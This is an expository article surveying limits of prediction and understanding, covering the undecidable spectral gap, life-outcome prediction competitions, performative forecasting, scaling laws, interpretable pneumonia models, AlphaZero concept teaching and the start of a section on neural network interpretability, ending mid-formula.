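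Undecidability can also depend on an unrealistically exact model. In 2020, Angelo Lucia and others proved a version of the spectral gap result for particles in a single line. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that adding energy at each particle, however little, makes the problem solvable for that whole family of materials. The original construction needs certain energies to cancel exactly, and the added energy prevents this. A physicist then has to check only chains up to a certain length, which depends on how much energy is added. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that such a simple change would work on the two-dimensional grid.

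Even when a problem is undecidable, part of the answer may be computable. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can decide whether the gap in an infinite material without edges is zero. It also gives a method for calculating upper limits on the gap, which come arbitrarily close to the true value if the computer runs for long enough. No general method can calculate equally good lower limits or determine how close an upper limit is to the true value.

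They applied the method to the kagome antiferromagnet, a model of a magnet whose particles form a lattice of triangles and hexagons. Its gap can be no larger than 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring particles. Simulations suggested a gap in 2011 and no gap in 2017, and physicists still do not know which is right. The general problem is undecidable, but that is no reason to think they will never find out, because this is one question about one material.

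## Why are human lives hard to predict from large datasets?

Nobody has a rule for a teenager's school grades like the one physicists have for the particles in a magnet, so researchers who want to predict grades must look for patterns in the records of other people's lives. In 2017 hundreds of researchers tried this in a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

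The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, and tested the children at home. The organisers gave each team 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), whether the family had faced eviction, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest.

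The organisers scored each prediction using R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average for every family. Of the 160 teams that made valid submissions, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average. Evictions happened to 6 per cent of the families in the training data and layoffs to 21 per cent. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, this difference makes the scores hard to compare between outcomes.

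The organisers also tried a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many others. The teams used very different methods but mostly went wrong on the same families. For each outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the actual results.

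### Two sources of error

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the error into two parts to find out why the predictions were so poor. One part is the error that even the best possible rule would make, and the other is the extra error from using a worse rule. Suppose three children have identical files at age nine, and at 15 their grade averages are 2, 3 and 4. Any rule that uses only the files must predict the same grade average for all three. The best prediction is their mean, 3, which gives a mean squared error of 0.67. A rule that predicts 3.5 has a mean squared error of 0.92. The extra 0.25 is the squared difference between 3.5 and 3.

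The same holds for a whole population. If *X* stands for the recorded facts, *Y* for the outcome, *f*(*X*) for the model's prediction and *m*(*X*) for the average outcome among people with the same recorded facts, then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − *m*(*X*))²],

where E means the average over everyone and Var(*Y* | *X*) is how much outcomes vary among people with identical files. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which no rule based on those facts can avoid. The second is the learning error, the gap between the model and the best possible rule.

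Suppose the recorded facts about children could explain at most 30 per cent of the variation in their grades, and a model explains 20 per cent. The 10-point gap is a practical limit, because data on more families or a better method could close it. The other 70 per cent is a limit relative to the recorded facts. More families or a better method couldn't reduce it, but recording something new about the children might.

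In practice, nobody knows how large the irreducible error is. To measure it directly, researchers would need many families with identical files, and with 12,942 variables there are none. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible files, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Researchers can still learn about the error by changing the number of people and the number of facts about each person separately. Adding more people reduces only the learning error. Adding more facts about each person reduces the irreducible error, but it can increase the learning error, since the model has more patterns to learn from the same number of people.

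### Asking the families

Lundberg and colleagues also conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families. They chose many of the children because their grades had been much better or worse than the Challenge's best model predicted. The lead interviewer in each conversation did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some prediction errors came from events after age nine. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable, happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. A boy given the pseudonym Charles attended an online school from the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. For one term he moved to the basement and played video games. The survey happened to cover that term, and he reported a grade average of 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned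 him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

Other errors came from facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't. When Lola was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 and she got 3.75. In other cases the survey covered the right topic, but too crudely. At nine, Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the worst of four possible answers. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

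It is easy to explain a child's grades afterwards by something like the loss of a parent, but other children lose a parent and keep up their grades. We also can't tell from 40 interviews how much of the total error each kind of problem causes. The interviews do suggest that a few well-chosen questions would not have fixed the predictions, since Lundberg and colleagues found no short list that would have helped for most of the children. One boy's landlord built him a gym, and a wealthy family in another state mentored another child. A survey that covered every such possibility would be enormous and would require data from far more families.

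### More outcomes, people and computing power

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Challenge's six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

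A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to change slowly or along a regular path, so an earlier measurement helps a lot. Even for these outcomes, complicated models added little. A formula that used only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted height at 15 as well as the best of the thousands of models. Across all the outcomes, the median gain over a single-variable formula was 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues did not test some of the newest methods, including neural networks designed for tables of data.

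The sample might also have been too small. A Dutch competition called PreFer largely removed this problem. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on about four million people, using official registers of the whole population with records of income, work, housing and family going back to the 1990s. The others trained theirs on survey data from fewer than a thousand people with known outcomes.

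PreFer used a different score, F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after the organisers matched the birth rates. It also made smaller errors than the register model when they tested both on the same people.

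The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child, and a formula based on that answer alone scored 0.64. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved it, so its performance was not limited by a shortage of people.

Newer kinds of AI did not help in PreFer either. One team tried a neural network trained on people's lives as sequences of events, and another adapted a large language model. Both scored 0.57, slightly below a much older method based on decision trees. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LifeSentence* that conventional methods may do badly because they ignore the order of events in a life, and they have adapted a language model to use that order.

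Language models may be more useful for turning new kinds of material into data. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Essays contain facts that a list of survey answers leaves out. Adding those facts can lower the irreducible error in the formula, as the question about wanting a child did, but applying a better method to the same data can't.

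### How much of it is chance?

Births are unusual because medical research gives an independent estimate of how much chance matters. Two couples of the same age may both start trying for a child in January, and one may conceive that month and the other two years later. Sivak and colleagues simulated this using the ages, partners and intentions of real women in the survey. In their simulation, every couple who wanted a child tried continuously, nobody changed their mind, and chance determined when a woman conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. They also included contraceptive failures, which they assumed caused between 1 and 17 per cent of births.

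They then gave a model everything except the results of chance. It scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's, well above the best team's 0.76. Chance in conception and pregnancy therefore explains some of the error, but missing facts, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance must explain the large remainder.

The ceiling could be lower or higher than estimated. Real couples split up, lose jobs and change their minds, which would lower it. It would rise if genetics or health records made it possible to measure some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between women of the same age.

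Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, used a similar approach to study how far tweets spread. They first tried to predict how often users would repost each of 852 million tweets containing links. A tweet's topic explained almost none of the variation, with an R² below 0.05. Adding information about the poster, especially how widely their earlier tweets had spread, raised R² to 0.42, or to 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Predictions based on past success alone were nearly as accurate as those using all the variables.

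They suspected that most of the remaining variation was due to luck. To test this, they built an artificial network of seven million users in which posts spread like an infection, and ran eight billion simulated cascades. The simulation let them give the forecaster perfect knowledge of who started each cascade and how infectious the post was. If all posts were equally infectious, the best possible R² was about 0.93. If infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent from post to post, it fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious posts spread further and less predictably. Small errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered R². In one case, raising the error from 20 to 30 per cent cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

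The forecaster's "perfect knowledge" did not include which users would pass a post on, because the simulation decided that by chance. With real people, such a choice may depend on whether somebody was awake, bored or annoyed at the time, and a company might record some of this. So the 0.60 limit depends on what the forecaster knew, just as the limit on predicting grades depends on what was in the children's files. Martin and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could predict a post's success before it started to spread, so they excluded forecasts made after that point, which do much better.

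### Missing facts or luck?

Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026), in *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, describe a growing view among sociologists that luck may substantially affect how people's lives turn out. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, warn against inferring this from low prediction scores. They argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to certain information, and that nobody can know how much predictions might improve because nobody knows what people will be able to measure in future. They also worry that calling lives unpredictable could discourage governments from using better predictions to prevent harm.

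The Challenge cannot settle this disagreement because all 160 teams had the same files. The teams all failed on the same families, but this would have happened whether those families' lives were ruled by chance or the files lacked a fact that every team needed.

Yan and Rahal are right that the limit on prediction depends on the information available, and PreFer supports them, since one question about people's plans was more useful for prediction than decades of official records. Their suggestion that life trajectories might one day be trivial to predict is much less well supported. A file that ends at age nine cannot include a death at twelve, and can include the causes of that death only if they already existed and somebody recorded them. Small differences that nobody recorded may also grow over the years, as small errors do in a weather forecast. For births, the simulation suggests that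 predictions could improve a good deal but not become perfect, at least with present biological knowledge. Nobody has a comparable estimate for school grades, so the low scores show how little the existing files reveal about a child's grades, but not how much anyone could ever know.

Researchers can also have sound knowledge about groups and still predict poorly for individuals. *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, an article in the online population research magazine N-IUSSP, describes a gap of roughly three years in length of life between educational or income groups. Within any one group, ages at death are spread over more than 25 years. A government has good reason to care about the three-year gap, but a person's income is little help in predicting when they will die.

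### Forecasts that change the outcome

The families in the Challenge never saw the predictions, which were made after the outcomes had happened. When people hear a forecast in time to act on it, they may change the outcome. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

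Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that forecasters can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. The same year, Herbert Simon made this argument about elections. Suppose that 80 per cent of a town's drivers would take the bridge if there were no forecast, and that for every 10 per cent of drivers an app forecasts will take it, 6 per cent of all drivers choose another route. A forecast of 80 per cent would be wrong, because only 32 per cent would then take the bridge, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct.

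*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains when such a forecast must exist. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, a curve shows the outcome that each forecast produces. A forecast comes true where the curve meets the diagonal, because there the outcome equals the forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Wolpert's machine with two lamps had no correct answer available because it could answer only yes or no.

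If the curve jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose every driver takes the bridge when the app forecasts 50 per cent or less, and every driver avoids it otherwise. Then every possible forecast will be wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think people's reactions are rarely smooth enough for the 1954 result to apply. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

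A correct forecast may also exist but be hard to find. The natural method is to publish a forecast, see what happens and publish the result as the next forecast. With the first group of drivers, this gives forecasts of 80, 32, 61, 44 and 54 per cent, gradually approaching 50. If the drivers reacted more strongly, so that a forecast of 80 per cent produced 20 and a forecast of 20 produced 80, the forecasts would alternate between 80 and 20 and never reach 50.

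In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning and called it performative prediction. A bank's model, for example, affects who gets a loan and how applicants behave, and so changes the data on which the bank trains its next model. They proved that repeated retraining settles down if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction training moves the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.6 for the first group of drivers and 1 for the second. The result also requires the error to vary smoothly with the data.

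A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning what people will do from steering them. A video site does both when it predicts that a visitor will like a clip and then puts the clip at the top of the page.

Paying forecasters for accuracy can reward them for steering the outcome. Suppose an analyst publishes the chance that a shaky bank will survive the month, and savers react to it. If she publishes 50 per cent, the true chance is 50 per cent. If she publishes 90 per cent, savers stay calm and the true chance becomes 86 per cent. A standard score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and failure as 0. The honest 50 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.25, and the exaggerated 90 per cent gives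 only 0.12. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that cases like this exist for every scoring rule that would reward honesty if forecasts had no effect on outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can even match the outcomes they cause, in every group of people, while having the worst possible accuracy score. The analyst's 50 per cent is an example if any change in her forecast moves the true chance nine-tenths as far in the same direction. In that case she could also earn the better score by publishing 10 per cent, which would frighten savers and cut the bank's chance of survival to 14 per cent.

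## Can a system be predicted without being understood?

An insurance company can't predict when any one customer will die, but it can forecast quite accurately how many of a million customers will die next year. If each has a 1 per cent chance of dying, independently of the others, about 10,000 will die, and the true number will usually be within 200 of that. The company can make this forecast without knowing why anyone dies, but the forecast relies on the deaths being independent, which they aren't in a pandemic.

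People can also understand a system that they can't predict. Geologists know why the San Andreas fault in California has earthquakes. Two plates of the Earth's crust grind past each other, stick, and then slip. But geologists can't predict the year of the next large earthquake.

### Averages

A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and each one hits others billions of times a second. Nobody could follow them all, yet air in a sealed, well-insulated flask keeps a steady temperature. Temperature reflects the molecules' average energy of motion, which stays steady because collisions pass energy around without changing the total. With so many molecules, the chance differences between them almost perfectly cancel out. Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. People could use this rule for nearly two centuries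 before most physicists accepted that the pressure comes from molecules striking the container's walls.

Temperature and pressure give a coarse-grained description of the gas, which groups many detailed states together and keeps only a few overall quantities. Ashby noted that an astronomer can treat a cluster of stars similarly, by asking whether the cluster will contract instead of where each star will go.

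This works only if the few quantities kept settle their own future well enough. Suppose *F* is the rule that turns one detailed state *x* into the next, and *g* is the rule that reduces a detailed state to its summary. There must then be a third rule, *G*, that needs only the summary:

*g*(*F*(*x*)) ≈ *G*(*g*(*x*)).

Predicting a system from a summary of its state requires that two states with the same summary today have nearly the same summary tomorrow. The grouped cellular automata of Israeli and Goldenfeld meet this condition exactly. The number of infected people in a town often fails it, because a hundred cases in one prison and a hundred cases scattered across the town can lead to very different epidemics. A modeller would have to track more quantities, such as the number of cases in each district.

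Climate averages can be forecast much further ahead than the weather because they depend mainly on how much energy the Earth takes in and gives off. The simplest climate model sets the two equal:

*S*(1 − *a*)/4 = σ*T*⁴.

Here *S* is the strength of sunlight, about 1,361 watts per square metre, *a* is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and σ is a known constant. Solving for *T*, the temperature at which the planet radiates heat to space, gives about −18 °C. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases hold back heat. The equation cannot predict rainfall in a particular valley, but using it does not require tracking storms, so the two-week limit on weather forecasts does not apply.

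An overall pattern can be predictable even when the details depend on chance. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin moves. Nobody can predict where a given coin will end up, especially if the order of moves is random. But the board ends up segregated, and a record of every move would add nothing to the explanation of why.

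### Patterns that no person chose

Schelling chose the preference in his model, but a neural network can find useful patterns that nobody put in and perhaps nobody can name. AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker for work on protein design and structure prediction (Manyika, 2026, *Introductory Notes*). AlphaFold is very accurate, but according to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, it gives people no explanation to learn and reason from. A biologist can search the predicted shape for a place where a drug might attach, without learning why the protein folds that way.

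It is hard to tell what such a network has missed when nobody knows the underlying rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore simulated planets moving under Newton's law of gravity. They trained a network to predict the planets' positions, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have been able to extend it from a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

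In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict the planets' paths, because he had found that they were ellipses, but he could not explain why they had that shape. Newton's law of gravity gave the same ellipses and also accounted for falling apples and the tides. The Transmitter argues that the practical value of understanding is that a short theory, unlike a collection of rules of thumb, can be applied to new problems. The orbit network could predict the positions of points of light in the sky, but nobody could use it to help send a rocket to the Moon.

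One network's failure does not show that prediction can never lead to the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause in the network's inductive biases, the assumptions in its design about which patterns are likely. If these caused the failure, a network with a different design might do better.

### Forecasting language models

The developers of a language model can forecast its average error before they train it, though nobody fully understands how the finished network works. To measure the error, they take text that the model has not seen, note the probability *p* that it gives to each next token (a word or part of a word), and average −ln *p*. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

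*L* ≈ 1.69 + 406/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 411/*D*⁰·²⁸.

*L* is the average error, *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives an error of 1.94, the same as that of a model that always gives the right token a probability of about one in seven. The 1.69 is an estimate of the irreducible error, which exists because people can continue the same sentence in different ways. A 2024 reanalysis estimated it at about 1.82, so the formula predicts the next model's error more reliably than it predicts the lowest error any model could reach.

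Developers cannot tell from a falling average error which skills a model will gain. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with up to 6 billion adjustable numbers got fewer than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

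Part of this jump may come from the scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability *p*³. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then mean getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right, a much steadier climb. But the jump is still real for people who use a model to add, because they want the whole sum to be right.

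Particular skills have remained hard to forecast in later work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Broader measures have been more predictable. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In 2025 it estimated that the length of task a leading model could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was a little over four months. A trend can therefore hold for years and still change speed, with little warning for people who don't know what drives it.

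### Is there a trade-off?

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, argues in a 2020 essay that prediction and understanding no longer go together, according to the institute's summary. Until recently, scientific instruments such as telescopes and mathematical models deepened people's understanding. Neural networks now often predict successfully in ways people cannot follow.

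Thinking Ahead Institute's *Fundamental limits to prediction* reports a 2016 talk in which Krakauer said that extra data stops helping at some point, after which progress depends on better models and theories. If he is right, scientists who give up on understanding will eventually find it harder to improve their predictions too, although AlphaFold shows how far they can get before then.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a more specific case from neuroscience. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, compares programs that read signals from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, and use them to move a robotic arm. One method, from 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the person intends to move that way. The firing rate of neuron *i* is

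*r*ᵢ = *b* + *k* cos(θ − θᵢ),

where θ is the intended direction, θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, and *b* and *k* are constants. The program draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, makes its length proportional to the firing rate, and adds up the arrows. If the preferred directions are evenly spread, the total points in the direction θ.

Researchers now think that typical neurons do not follow the cosine rule and that the preferred directions are not evenly spread. The method was still useful for nearly three decades, partly because a person's brain compensates for some of the program's errors during live use. The method is also easy to reason about, since anyone who understands the formula can see without calculating that the arm would tend to drift left if too many neurons preferred left.

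Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, Chirimuuta judges whether a model is intelligible by whether scientists can foresee its consequences without exact calculation. The 1986 method passes this test, but a 2012 neural network that decodes arm movements more accurately does not. Even with all its equations written out, the network would have too many interacting terms for a scientist to see what changing one would do. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists give up understanding to gain accuracy.

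In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models may be harder to understand but deny that this makes the brain harder to understand. Neuroscientists use models only as a means to understanding the brain. Crook and Kästner imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly but predicts badly. Alice's model has all five. She forgets one and makes mistakes with the others, but still predicts better than Bob. They conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, even though he understands his model better than she understands hers.

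The example is weaker than it looks because Crook and Kästner count the ability to predict as part of understanding. Someone who copied correct answers from a sealed machine would also predict better than Bob. Unlike that person, Alice has some idea of which factors matter and how much. Researchers have to work this out for a large network after training.

A study of short-term memory that Crook and Kästner also describe is more persuasive. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items over a delay. In some networks, the strength of the connections changed briefly with use, as in the brain, and in others it did not. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with changeable connections worked better after losing some of their connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about what such connections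 might do in a brain without explaining every number in the networks. Crook and Kästner grant that only research can show whether complex models will deepen understanding in general. Chirimuuta's examples do show that relying on a single model has a drawback.

### The link between model and world

Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence linking a model to the world limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. Schelling's checkerboard model is completely transparent, but when he published it, it showed only that preferences about neighbours could produce segregation. Nobody had shown that these preferences affected where real people moved. Surveys in the 1990s gave some evidence that they did, and the model then began to explain segregation in real cities, although its rules had not changed.

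Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 conditions more accurately than earlier methods. Much less is known about why its patterns go with those conditions. The third guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 91 per cent of the time. Its makers suggested that this supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones.

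The comparison shows that opacity alone cannot explain why scientists learn more from some networks than from others. Opacity can still be a problem, because researchers need some idea of what a network is responding to in order to collect evidence for the link. They found out about the grooming only by investigating what the network was responding to. Sullivan accepts that a system would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs.

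The Deep Patient network was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. For other diseases, the network may have based its predictions partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order a test. Such a decision can help predict a disease without causing it, so a patient can't avoid the disease by refusing the test.

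### When a good forecast is a bad guide

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals hoped to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another method, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, one of which predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with asthma.

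Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than offset the added risk. A hospital could have used this pattern to forecast its deaths as long as it kept treating these patients the same way, but using it to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that produced the pattern.

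Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 10 per cent of other patients die with ordinary care, and 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if the hospital sent them home. Computer scientists write the two risks for asthmatic patients as

P(death | asthma) = 0.05

and

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.20.

The first is the share of deaths among patients whom doctors treated as usual. The "do" in the second means that somebody steps in and changes the treatment. If the records contain no asthmatic patients who went home, no method can work out the 20 per cent from the records alone, however many patients they cover. Somebody has to add knowledge of how asthma affects the lungs or run an experiment, which would be unethical here.

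Caruana's team decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and might have learned similar patterns that nobody would notice.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient and a few combined effects for pairs of facts, and a doctor can look at each curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason. The model was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with.

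Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that puts deep networks at the hard-to-understand end of modern methods and decision trees at the easy end. The pneumonia model is an exception to the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for records with a few dozen facts per patient. Doctors could find and change its misleading curves because it was readable, but they still had to use their own knowledge to decide what the curves should be.

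### Learning from a network

Researchers can try to teach people what an opaque network has learned instead of replacing it with a simpler one. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many ideas human players use could be read from AlphaZero's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that human players do not have.

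They treated an idea as a direction *v* in the space of the network's internal numbers. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal numbers at the same point in a preferred and a rejected line, they looked for the simplest *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The idea is then more strongly present in the preferred line. They reversed the inequality for ideas that AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding.

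Most of the directions that Schut and colleagues found were of no use for teaching. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating an idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because the ideas were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between human grandmasters.

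Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in a three-stage experiment. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
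| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25 per cent right to 47 per cent. Of the 13 ideas tested, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, most players would have continued an attack on the black king, but AlphaZero pulled its queen back and regrouped on the other side of the board. One grandmaster called a plan in another puzzle useful but "not natural".

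Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because it involved only four players. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for stranger moves in general, rather than the particular ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated puzzles would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The scores may also understate what the players learned. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that in the last stage the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

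It is harder to say whether the grandmasters understood the ideas. Schut and colleagues had no written definition to compare with the players' comments, and they warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. The players had at least learned to find some good moves in positions they had not seen, which they could not have done by memorising AlphaZero's answers.

Physicists may want more than that. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers will soon produce solutions that no physicist can follow. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" because he thinks the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes that new tools, perhaps also based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable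 pieces. The method used with the grandmasters may not carry over, since science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. A grandmaster can also win without being able to explain the right move, but a physicist has to explain a result to other physicists.

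## How far are trained neural networks understood?

Schut and colleagues could read every number inside AlphaZero, but they had to discard more than 97 per cent of the directions they found before they had anything to teach the grandmasters. People who study language models have the same difficulty. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, print its roughly 32 billion adjustable numbers and record every multiplication behind each word it produces, but people lack an account of what the numbers do.

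Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts and their interactions. In October 2026 one researcher in the field estimated that about 90 per cent of the parts examined in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models.

### What a neuron does

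For each token of text, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers and passes it through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to the list. Much of what they add comes from neurons, and Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these. A neuron in such a model compares the current list, *x*, with two fixed lists of its own, *g* and *u*. Its activation, which measures how strongly it fires, is

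*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*).

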